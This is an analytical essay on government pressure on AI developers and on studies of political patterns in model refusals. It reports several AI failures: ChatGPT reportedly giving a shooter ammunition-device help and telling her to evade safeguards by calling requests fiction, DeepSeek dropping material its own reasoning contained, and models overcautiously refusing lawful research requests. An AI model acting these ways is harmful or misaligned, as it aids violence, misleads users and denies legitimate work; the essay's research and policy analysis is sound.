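On 3 December a federal judge ordered the release, on 8 December, of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, apart from passages about making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law against disclosing users' electronic communications, but the judge found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI is also contesting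 an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

These lawsuits put pressure on every AI developer, whatever Parliament does. A cautious company will report more people, because it may face years of litigation if it fails to report a killer, while someone it reports needlessly may never find out or may be too embarrassed to sue.

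OpenAI's published figures don't show whether it has reported more users to the police over planned violence, as the ministers wanted. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, 620 requests for other account data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 75, 224 and 10 for the previous six months. Requests for content nearly doubled and the other two kinds nearly tripled, but these are requests from officials for data, not reports that OpenAI made to the police. The newer page also lists 126,597 child safety reports to an American clearinghouse, but gives no figure for users reported over planned violence.

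### More reports to the police, or more transparency

It is easy to see why the ministers applied pressure. OpenAI had noticed a dangerous user, and its employees had discussed calling the police. Banning her did not keep her off ChatGPT or away from guns, and nobody outside the company knew enough to step in. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Solomon as saying that the government wanted companies to escalate such cases whenever they had the opportunity. Once ministers knew all this, waiting two years for a statute would have been hard to defend.

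British Columbia's claim about one telephone call is less certain. It holds only if police would have found the messages alarming and done something that still made a difference eight months later. But unlike the ban, a call would have given them a chance to intervene.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued against a reporting duty in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, soon after the ministers' meeting. He accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her, but thinks a general duty would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Rules about what a chatbot writes are different from rules that make a company monitor what people tell it. If the threshold for reporting is too low, innocent users could face police investigations. The same logic would apply to companies that carry email or store documents, and so to nearly everything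 people write.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom discuss a killing they intend to commit. The company's review catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. The police then receive about 50,000 reports on harmless people, or more than 550 for each genuine threat reported. Careful human review can reduce that number, but a looser threshold raises it, and every needless report takes police time away from genuine threats.

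Geist would instead make companies publish their standards for contacting the police, along with annual totals. Solomon had to meet with executives to learn how OpenAI's policy worked. If the published standards were too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones. The bill largely follows this approach, and requires a review, after five years, of whether to impose a reporting duty.

Transparency alone would not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff could have misjudged this user even if the company had published its old threshold in full. Publishing a very detailed threshold would also help a careful attacker stay below it. But annual totals would have shown outsiders how many people the company was reporting. Geist's plan is a better basis for a law than Eby's because nobody yet has the figures needed to set a sensible mandatory threshold.

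Users would still be monitored under the bill. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* points out that a chatbot can't interrupt people who express violent intentions unless something checks every conversation. A classifier can do this without any employee reading the text, though, and OpenAI already scans conversations by choice.

In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes also call for a statute, but warn that starting with police reporting would neglect the design of the chatbots themselves. Later reporting supports their warning. In autumn 2026, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on improving an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. It had also reportedly told her that she could get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional. If the report is accurate, the model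 gave her operational help, and a call to the police would have addressed only part of the failure. Developers will now have a reason to distrust users who say they are writing fiction, which will inconvenience novelists.

### Whether the Canadian pressure was legitimate

Fraser plainly made a threat. He told the company what he wanted and what the government would do if the company refused. But he threatened legislation on the same subject, which would have to go through Parliament and could be challenged in court. A threat to hold up an unrelated permit would have been much worse. The objection to Fraser's approach is that a company can give in before Parliament or the courts scrutinize the legislation.

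The pressure was mostly public. Canadians could read what the ministers wanted and what OpenAI promised, but not the reporting criteria. OpenAI's April statement on community safety still describes its threshold as an "imminent and credible risk", but staff now apply it to people they would previously have left alone, a change users would hardly notice by comparing the old and new wording.

The ministers wanted the police to hear about people who might kill someone, and did not ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing any subject. The demand still affects speech indirectly, because looser criteria for reporting users will include more people who are angry, ill or writing a thriller. Solomon's request to recheck old messages also affected people who wrote them when OpenAI's threshold was stricter.

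In the United States, a First Amendment claim against similar pressure would probably fail. Under *Vullo*, a plaintiff must show that an official used a threat to punish or suppress speech, and these ministers wanted information to reach the police. If Fraser had demanded that ChatGPT refuse to write about school shootings, the same threat would look unlawful under that test. A Fourth Amendment claim would be stronger, because a private company's search can count as the government's if officials pushed for it. OpenAI scanned conversations before any minister asked, which weakens the claim against its routine checks. The recheck would be easier to challenge, although Altman said it had already started.

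Canada's constitution raises a similar problem. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights affected. Canada may limit such rights only if the limit is "prescribed by law", and a promise in a letter is not a law. If a court attributed OpenAI's reports to the government, ministers would find them harder to justify than reports made under a statute.

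On balance, the pressure was justified as an emergency response, but it should not become permanent. Ten months after the shooting, the government still has no statute in force that governs these reports.

### Missouri's letters about Donald Trump

The remaining cases do not concern extremism, but officials could use the same methods to change what a model writes about it.

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots, which had allegedly put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey called the rankings misleading, suggested they might violate Missouri's consumer protection law, and demanded documents about how the companies suppress or downgrade material to produce curated answers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT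 to criticize Trump* notes that the demand could cover nearly everything a company has written about training its model.

Bailey objected to the ranking itself, which is an opinion about a politician. He could have had a legitimate case if a company had falsely advertised its chatbot as free of bias, but the remedy would then be to correct the advertisement. He announced his campaign as a fight against a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". If his main concern was antisemitism, it is hard to explain why he had not written to Elon Musk's company xAI by the time Platformer published its column, since xAI's chatbot Grok had recently called itself "MechaHitler".

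Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general may not use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how a company's product ranks the president. Her view seems right under either test, because Bailey had enforcement power, named the answer he disliked and cited a law the companies might have broken. Bailey had himself helped to pursue *Murthy v. Missouri*, his state's suit over jawboning. The JAWBONE Act would not cover him, because he was a state official.

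None of the three companies that Platformer contacted publicly defended its chatbot's answers. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, said that officials who send such letters often don't need to win in court, because the documents they obtain may contain something embarrassing. She also thought that companies would rather appease politicians than fight them. Their silence doesn't prove that any of them changed its model, but it meant that nobody with both the standing and the money to object did so on users' behalf.

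### Federal contracts

That same month, Trump issued an executive order on "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. Roose reports in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had recently won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each.

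In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from vendors, such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works. Agencies also had to ask vendors for a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance is milder than Trump's speech about ridding models of "woke Marxist lunacy", because a vendor can meet much of it by supplying documents.

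As a customer, the government may specify how its own copy of a model behaves, and the order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But a developer may use the same underlying model for everyone, and if it retrains that model to satisfy an agency, the public gets the agency's version too. Lakier told Roose that withholding contracts over disfavoured answers looked like unconstitutional jawboning, though that description is fair only if officials expect the public version to change.

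"Neutrality" is also very hard to define. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the standard too vague for any provider to meet. If an agency asks a model whether a movement that bombs empty military offices is "extremist", an official could treat either answer as ideological. A vendor that wants to keep its contract will try to guess which answer the current administration prefers.

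In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, by contrast, the government wanted fewer restrictions. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

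Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticising the government's position. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge. Neither interim ruling settled whether the designation was lawful.

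The department was entitled to choose another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms. The designation was a more serious step because it could cost Anthropic business with other military contractors. That makes the designation closer to what Vullo did to the NRA than to an ordinary failed negotiation. A future administration could threaten the same penalty against a developer whose model writes too sympathetically about a group that officials call extremist.

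### The allegations against the Biden administration

Republicans say the Biden administration did much the same. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority published a staff report accusing Biden's officials of pressing AI companies to censor lawful speech. The majority cited public policies that asked developers to reduce bias and harmful outputs, including Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

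These policies are evidence of what the administration wanted, but they can't show that any company changed an answer because of them. "Harmful" is a vague word, and a developer that expects regulation may treat an official suggestion as an instruction, but asking companies to reduce bias is not a threat. Developers also had their own reasons to reduce bias. In early 2024 Google's Gemini drew the American Founding Fathers as racially diverse, which angered many conservatives, but a company can overcorrect for bias without pressure from the White House.

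Proof would require private messages like those in *Murthy* and company records showing what happened next. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether Biden's officials had pressured them over their AI products, according to Platformer. The report had presumably not settled the question, since he still needed to ask so many companies. The allegation is plausible because the same administration had pressed Facebook hard over vaccines, but the public policies alone do not prove it.

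### The cases compared

| Case | Lever | Demand | Openness | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and OpenAI, 2026 | Ministerial summons and proposed legislation | Report more potentially violent users to the police | Demand and reply public, detailed criteria not | Explicit: change or face a new law | Four commitments; bill without a reporting duty still in committee |
| Missouri and four developers, 2025 | Consumer protection law and demands for documents | Explain, and implicitly change, answers about Trump | Public letters | Possible legal action | No publicly known change to a model |
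| Federal order on "woke AI", 2025 | Purchasing conditions | Supply "truth-seeking" and "neutral" models | Public order and guidance | Loss of federal contracts | Contract terms and paperwork; effect on public models unclear |
| Defense Department and Anthropic, 2026 | Contracts and a supply chain designation | Drop two limits on military use | Began in private talks, then became public | Explicit: lose government business | Mixed interim court rulings in March and April |
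| Biden administration and AI developers (alleged) | Executive policy | Reduce bias and harmful outputs | Policies public, any private pressure unknown | Unproven | No proven change to a model |

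## Traces of state restrictions in what models refuse

Nobody outside the companies knows whether Missouri's letters or the federal order on "woke AI" changed any model's answers. But researchers can send a model thousands of requests and check whether its refusals match a government's restrictions. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly for criticism of governments and often with a focus on China.

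A high refusal rate is weak evidence of state restrictions, because an overcautious model refuses many kinds of requests. The evidence would be stronger if a model helped with a request about one country and refused the same request about another, or if it began refusing soon after a government acted while still answering questions on other subjects. Even then, the refusals would show only that the model follows a political line. Someone would need a law, a leaked instruction or the company's records to find out who set it.

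### Flyers and limericks in ten countries

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, researchers made seven requests about each of four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general. They repeated every request five times, which produced 13,524 answers. They ran the tests in March 2026, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and switched off the extra safety filters of the cloud companies that hosted the models.

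| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| Argument justifying violence, or satire depicting or endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

The difference in refusal rates between permissive and restrictive places was statistically significant only for flyers and limericks. Models refused an average of 45 per cent of these requests for China, according to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026). Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer or a limerick, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 per cent of these requests for the permissive places and 59 per cent for the restrictive ones.

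Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles all five times it was asked for each, but refused all five requests for one against Xi Jinping. One refusal included the claim that it could not criticise Xi "or any other political leader". Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king of Thailand and cited Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, which don't apply in Australia. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, so this citation does not prove that Google programmed the model to follow Thai law.

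Some of the refusals may reflect the risk to the user rather than state influence. The request for a flyer began with "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the country, and never mentioned Australia. It could easily be read as coming from someone in Riyadh who might go to prison for handing the flyer out. The opinions that models gave fit this explanation. Models were more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments, so they did not generally favour the repressive ones. But they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to join a protest against a repressive government, and 57 per cent of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the equivalent answers about permissive places.

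The Oversight Board argues that people in Brisbane who want to protest against China might get less help from models than those protesting against someone else. That may well be true, but the researchers did not test it, which they could have done by adding "Brisbane" to the request. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and because it protects political speech, a law against criticising its leaders can't be the reason. Some models may treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject.

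The requests about violence are the closest to extremism. One asked for "a reasoned argument" that violence against a particular authority is justified, much like the student's essay on the ANC, except that the targets are in power today. Models refused more than nine in ten of these requests, at nearly the same rate for democracies and dictatorships. This gives no sign of any state's restrictions, but with so many refusals, one would be hard to see. Developers do have a choice about this, since Gemini 3 Flash wrote the argument 46 per cent of the time, drawing on ideas such as just war theory and the right to revolution.

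The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the causes of what it found. Calvert contrasts this with a policy statement the US Federal Trade Commission proposed the same month, about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. All but one of the commission's examples were hypothetical.

### The same request with only the country changed

Chile and Saudi Arabia differ in many ways besides their laws on speech. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, reduced this problem by writing sets of requests that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. In each set, one version was about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place. Every request was lawful and peaceful. Some asked for help organising people, for example to sign a petition or hold a rally, and others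 for help writing an individual's opinion piece. Half of the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. The researchers sent 216 political requests to each of ten models: four American, four Chinese and two small ones published for anyone to run.

The Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about foreign democracies and 28.5 per cent of those about invented places. Adjusted for the other features of the requests, the gap between China and the democracies was 62 percentage points. One model, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada, but when the request involved Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels instead.

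The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused 59.7 per cent of the organising requests and 32.6 per cent of the opinion requests, a difference of 27.1 points. Opposing the government added only 15.0 points. Even for activity that supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6 to 53.7 per cent when the user wanted to bring other people together. A restriction only on criticism of Beijing would not explain that increase. The result matches earlier research, which Liu and colleagues cite, showing that censors of Chinese social media left a good deal of criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

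Doubao refused organising requests far more often than opinion requests, while DeepSeek refused both at about the same rate. Refusals also rose by 8 points for requests to organise something with no political content, such as a book drive for a library, so a small part of the effect may come from a tendency to refuse organising requests in general.

Liu and colleagues also compared models simply by country of origin, but this worked badly. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for non-political ones. But of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produce a difference at least that large. The difference vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found similarly mixed results. Two Russian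 models refused most often about Russian politicians, but a version of Google's Gemini with safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, and many models showed no home-country pattern.

Models from different countries also differ in size, training data and the habits of the companies that build them. Any of these could explain why one refuses more than another. When researchers give one model two requests that differ only in the place names, these factors stay the same, so any difference in the answers must come from the place.

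The reason for the refusals is less clear. The American models also refused 22.9 per cent of requests about China and none about foreign democracies, so some of the effect may come from the danger of political organising in China, regardless of who built the model. This is hard to check because the foreign countries in the experiment were all democracies. Adding Saudi Arabia would help, because a model should refuse requests about it as often as those about China if the refusals are meant to protect users, but only as often as those about Canada if they are meant to protect the model's own government. Still, the gap between China and foreign democracies was about 39 percentage points larger for the Chinese models than for the American ones, and concern for users seems unlikely to explain all of that.

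The Chinese models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. They could apparently have distinguished these requests from attempts to organise people. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled such criticism as not organising 95.2 per cent of the time.

### Answers that leave things out

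Counting refusals misses answers that look helpful but avoid the point. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such answers in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked the model in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 topics (1.9 per cent) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11 per cent), the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them.

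The researchers also passed the reasoning to a related DeepSeek model and had it write its own answer. The original answers lacked words such as "transparency" and "oversight" more often than the new ones did. This shows that in those cases DeepSeek had the material and left it out.

The keyword test is crude because an answer can discuss a subject without repeating the words of the question. Qiu and colleagues also compared only 20 topics unrelated to China, including "Terrorism" and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and found no suppression on them. But if DeepSeek dropped the keywords from 11 per cent of answers on every subject, a sample of 20 would still contain no cases roughly one time in ten. One question about terrorism in general also can't show how the model handles a particular movement.

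Liu and colleagues found that the models' answers also depended on language. When they repeated their experiment in Chinese, about 23 per cent of the Chinese models' political answers were hedged or evasive and gave only part of the help requested, compared with 2 per cent in English. The gap in outright refusals between China and foreign democracies shrank to 18 points, but rose to 32 points when evasive answers were included. Counting only outright refusals would therefore make the models seem much freer in Chinese than they are.

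### Changes that no company announced

To see whether a model changed after a government acted, researchers have to ask it the same questions repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that does this every two weeks. It gives models 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asks them to repeat the text. Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of the pages on subjects that are sensitive in China.

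Two increases in refusals by American models stood out. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, during heavy news coverage of ceasefire talks over Gaza. GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent in the first week of September, the same week Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. OpenAI had announced no change on either subject.

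These figures are the closest thing to evidence of political pressure on a model in a democracy, but they are weak. Each percentage is probably based on about ten pages, so the rise on abortion came from just two. The system tracks 52 subject categories in several models, so some jump is bound to coincide with something in the news. GPT-5 did not become stricter about Israel when GPT-4.1 did, which would be odd if OpenAI had changed its policy under pressure. The Texas bill was about pills, not encyclopedia articles on the history of abortion.

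Dai and colleagues checked whether the abortion refusals were due to chance by sending GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. One attempt every two weeks is therefore not enough to date a change with confidence.

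### Four possible causes

A model might refuse because a law requires it, because officials pressured the developer, because of its training data, or because the developer made it cautious about anything that looks risky. These causes can overlap, and the studies are much more informative about some than others.

There is good evidence that developers in China have a legal duty to restrict what their models say. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reporting that the Chinese internet regulator makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Given this evidence and the 62-point gap, the law is most likely the main cause of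 the Chinese models' refusals about China, though the evidence doesn't show that the law required each refusal. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers who are unsure what the law prohibits may make their models refuse more than the state wants, which would be collateral censorship, but their experiment can't separate this from other causes.

The evidence is weakest for informal pressure. The timing of the changes that Dai and colleagues recorded is suggestive, but a private call from an official and a change of mind within the company would produce the same refusals. None of these studies connects a known contact between officials and a developer to a measured change in that developer's model.

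Training data can spread a state's influence without anyone contacting the developer. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Waight and others that state-controlled media in the training text made models more favourable to the leaders and institutions those media promote. This could help explain why American models are more wary about China. It can't fully explain DeepSeek's answers, because the model included the missing material in its reasoning and then left it out of its answers.

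General caution best explains the refusals about violence, which hardly varied by country. Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged an article on human rights abuses in Turkmenistan as violent, along with a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Caution explains these odd results too. Western models' refusal to mock the king of Thailand also seems more likely to come from caution and training data than from a secret arrangement with the Thai palace. But caution alone can't explain why a model helps with a petition in Canada and refuses to help with the same petition in China.

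### Restrictions that travel with the model

Whether a restriction reaches people abroad depends partly on where the developer put it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download and run it. If the developer trained the model to refuse a subject, every copy will refuse it unless someone retrains it. A filter that runs on the developer's own servers doesn't affect downloaded copies.

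DeepSeek's restrictions are found both in its online service and in its models' weights. When Qiu and colleagues used the company's service, it blocked four of their requests with the message "Content Exists Risk". Someone running DeepSeek's weights on another computer presumably wouldn't get that message. The Oversight Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud, with the extra filters switched off, and asked whether China's leaders and institutions were doing a good job and deserved support or protest. DeepSeek-V3 sided with the authorities in all 60 of the answers it gave, compared with 2 per cent of Grok 4 Fast's answers. The requests never passed through a DeepSeek server, so the bias must have come from the weights.

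When a developer adds a restriction also affects how easily someone can remove it. Ball and Hackemann explain that a model can't reproduce facts its developer removed before pre-training unless someone supplies them again. Later training on which answers to prefer is shallower, and someone with the skill and computing power can undo it with more training. Filters and hidden instructions are the easiest to change, because the developer doesn't need to alter the model.

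Suppose the British government persuades a developer to make its model refuse to write essays defending armed struggle. If the developer adds a filter for British users, a student in Nairobi can still get an essay defending the ANC's armed struggle. If it trains the refusal into the model's weights and publishes them, a Kenyan school that runs the model on its own computers will get the British restriction and may never learn where it came from. A company that hosts its model can also spread the restriction by applying one rule worldwide, but it can quickly reverse that rule.

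### Whether safety research helps censors

Developers use the same training to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb and to stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann conclude that researchers in alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". A government that wants to control what people read can also use every improvement in filtering data, teaching refusals or catching forbidden answers. Companies can misuse the methods too. After Elon Musk objected to some of Grok's answers, the model's tone soon moved towards his politics, apparently because of new hidden instructions.

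Ball and Hackemann want the research to continue. They point to people who killed themselves after talking to badly designed chatbots, and to the help that terrorists could get from a model without safeguards. They propose more transparency, better tests for censorship and more competition between developers. They also consider a libertarian objection, that Microsoft does not check what people write in Word and AI companies should not check what people write with their models. On this view, people should welcome the tricks that get round a model's restrictions, much as people under repressive governments welcome tools that get round internet censorship. The comparison with Word is fair for an essay the user could have written anyway, but a model could also help someone design a bomb, which Word cannot do.

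Other critics think the danger is exaggerated because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models outright, as China has done, and courts in democracies can stop officials who abuse their power. Bans do show that censors have other tools, but omissions in a model's answers are harder to notice than a ban. Courts offer limited protection if nobody can prove that officials caused a refusal, which was the difficulty in *Murthy*.

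More precise training helps whoever writes a model's rules, including censors. The Chinese models that refused harmless criticism were restricted imprecisely. Greater precision would let a developer build a model that answers a historian studying ISIS propaganda but refuses a recruiter who wants to write it. It would also let censors permit most criticism and suppress only the criticism they fear, which users would find harder to notice. Abandoning more precise training would leave historians with less useful models and would not stop a determined government.

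### Lawful questions about extremism

None of these studies was designed to measure how often models refuse ordinary, lawful questions about terrorism and extremism. Tests that focus on extremism mostly measure the opposite mistake, answering when the model should refuse. *XGUARD* (2025) uses 3,840 prompts to test whether models will produce extremist material. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* reports a test of 27 models in which about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help. That figure is alarming and gives governments good reason to take an interest. But a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers, so a minister who sees only those results cannot tell how refusals affect historians and students.

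Biology shows that researchers can measure the other mistake as well. *RefusalBench* (2026) put legitimate research requests to a range of models and found that they refused 20.0 per cent of 4,226 attempts. Three models refused more than half. There appears to be no published equivalent for extremism, though a few studies come close:

- *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes researchers who used models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. On average the models refused 44 per cent of the requests, although the researchers had explained who they were. Some refusals cited a ban on content that "promotes or glorifies violence", which is a strange way to treat the people who were shot.
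- *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that virtually every model trained to follow instructions refused survey questions about whether violence or terrorism can be justified. A model that won't give its own opinion may still explain other people's, so this shows less than it seems to.
- *ConsistencyAI* (2025) recorded 95 failed responses among 37,500 queries. Of these, 67 were about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, all from two models by the French company Mistral. The researchers thought this might be a sign of censorship but said it needed further study. It could also be a technical fault.

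*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a new test of how chatbots handle conversations about violent extremism. Windeler and Rice are developing the test partly in response to Tumbler Ridge. The test would be much more useful if it also counted the lawful questions that models refuse.

The most important gap is that no study appears to have tested whether pressure from a democratic government has made any model refuse lawful questions about extremism more often. Chinese models show that a state's restrictions can leave clear traces, but China imposes its restrictions by law and across a wide range of political topics. A quiet request from a British or Canadian official might change one model's refusal rate on one subject by a few percentage points.

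Researchers could look for an effect of that size by sending every major model a few hundred lawful requests, including the essay on the ANC and the letter about Palestine Action, and repeating each one dozens of times a month. For comparison, they would also need to send similar questions on a subject that no minister had raised, such as organised crime. If officials then summoned one developer, and refusals rose only in that developer's models and only on the subject the officials had complained about, the rise would be hard to explain as coincidence. Such a test in early 2026 could have shown whether ChatGPT refused more requests about school shootings after OpenAI's meeting in Ottawa, but not whether the ministers had asked for the change or OpenAI had guessed that they would like it.

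## What states and AI developers already do together on extremism

Much of the contact between governments and AI developers over extremism is calmer than the ministers' confrontation with OpenAI in Ottawa. Officials sit on committees with companies, sign pledges with them and test their models, usually with the companies' agreement. This voluntary work on dangers from AI is called safety cooperation. It can change what a chatbot will write without anyone making a threat, because somebody has to decide what counts as extremist, and a developer may then build that decision into its model.

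### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to keep terrorists from using their services. It is a non-profit that technology companies run and largely pay for. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* counts 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven, including Anthropic, joined that year, and X left to concentrate on its own safety work.

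A member must publicly forbid terrorist or violent extremist activity, let users report content and appeal decisions, and take an interest in technical tools against terrorism. It must also regularly publish figures on what it takes down, commit to the United Nations' human rights principles for business, and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. These criteria suit companies that host posts. A chatbot developer has few posts to take down, and it can apparently meet the transparency requirement without publishing how often its model refuses lawful questions.

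GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of digital fingerprints, or hashes. When a member finds an ISIS execution video, for example, it adds the file's hash to the database with a label. If someone uploads the same video to another member's service, that company's software finds the match, and the company decides under its own rules what to do. The database holds about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items. Nearly all of these are images and videos, and about 200 are texts.

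At first, members could add only images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS. That list did not cover the white supremacist who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and streamed the killings live. GIFCT began allowing attackers' own footage that year, and later manifestos and branded propaganda. It now applies its own criteria instead of following "any single government list".

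GIFCT had good reason to widen the category, since leaving Christchurch out of the database would have been indefensible. But the public can read the UN list and people on it can ask to be removed, whereas only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can search the database. A filmmaker whose documentary matches a hash can't look it up.

About 92 per cent of the hashes carry a label for a type of behaviour, and three quarters of those concern the glorification of terrorist acts. Recruitment and instruction account for 6 per cent, and imminent credible threats for 2 per cent. Glorification can be a crime in Britain but is mostly protected speech in the United States. GIFCT says its criteria target "high-severity content" from terrorists and violent extremists, which should exclude most lawful commentary, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. Members had left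 feedback on only about 2 per cent of the hashes, and nearly all of it agreed with the label. This could mean that the database is accurate or that companies seldom check it.

The board that funds the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has no government members. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats, and Discord and Twitch hold elected seats for 2026. Governments do sit on GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee, alongside civil society experts. Australia's government is a vice-chair, and the German and Dutch governments joined recently. The committee gives advice but cannot order a company to remove anything.

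In an open letter in 2020, Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups objected to the governments' role. They also warned that nobody outside the companies could check the database for mistakes, and that removals could destroy evidence of war crimes. In 2021, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights. GIFCT cites that assessment as a reason for adding elected board seats, which it filled in late 2025. GIFCT also accepts in its human rights policy that "the state duty to protect human rights" applies directly to its work because governments take part, so the forum is harder to defend as purely private.

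The category may widen again. The advisory committee's chair, Jonathan Russell, writes in the annual report that international consensus on how to define the problem has weakened, and that new threats are often "post-ideological". He still argues that narrowing GIFCT's remit would be an abrogation of responsibility. The Southport murders support his view. But a private database needs more outside scrutiny when governments and companies agree less about what extremism is.

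GIFCT also runs a system for coordinating its members' response to attacks, which it activated 14 times in 2025. One activation came in May, when an attacker in Pirkkala, Finland, streamed the stabbing of several people. When a perpetrator produces such footage, the board decides whether members should share hashes of it, and GIFCT alerts the relevant governments. Members later receive bulletins on the attack and any ideology behind it, and officials join the debriefings. Responding quickly is useful, but early accounts of an attacker's beliefs are often wrong.

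### What fingerprints can do for a chatbot

A hash can identify a file that someone has already found. If a user asks a chatbot for a recruitment leaflet, the model writes a new one, so a database of hashes contains nothing to match it. If the user asks again, the wording will be different.

An AI developer could still use the database to check images that users upload, remove known propaganda videos from its training data, or catch an image generator that reproduces a known poster almost exactly. A match doesn't reveal what the user wants, though, because a content moderator who uploads an ISIS poster for translation will trigger the same match as a sympathiser. GIFCT names more than twenty services that use the database or are connecting to it, including Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

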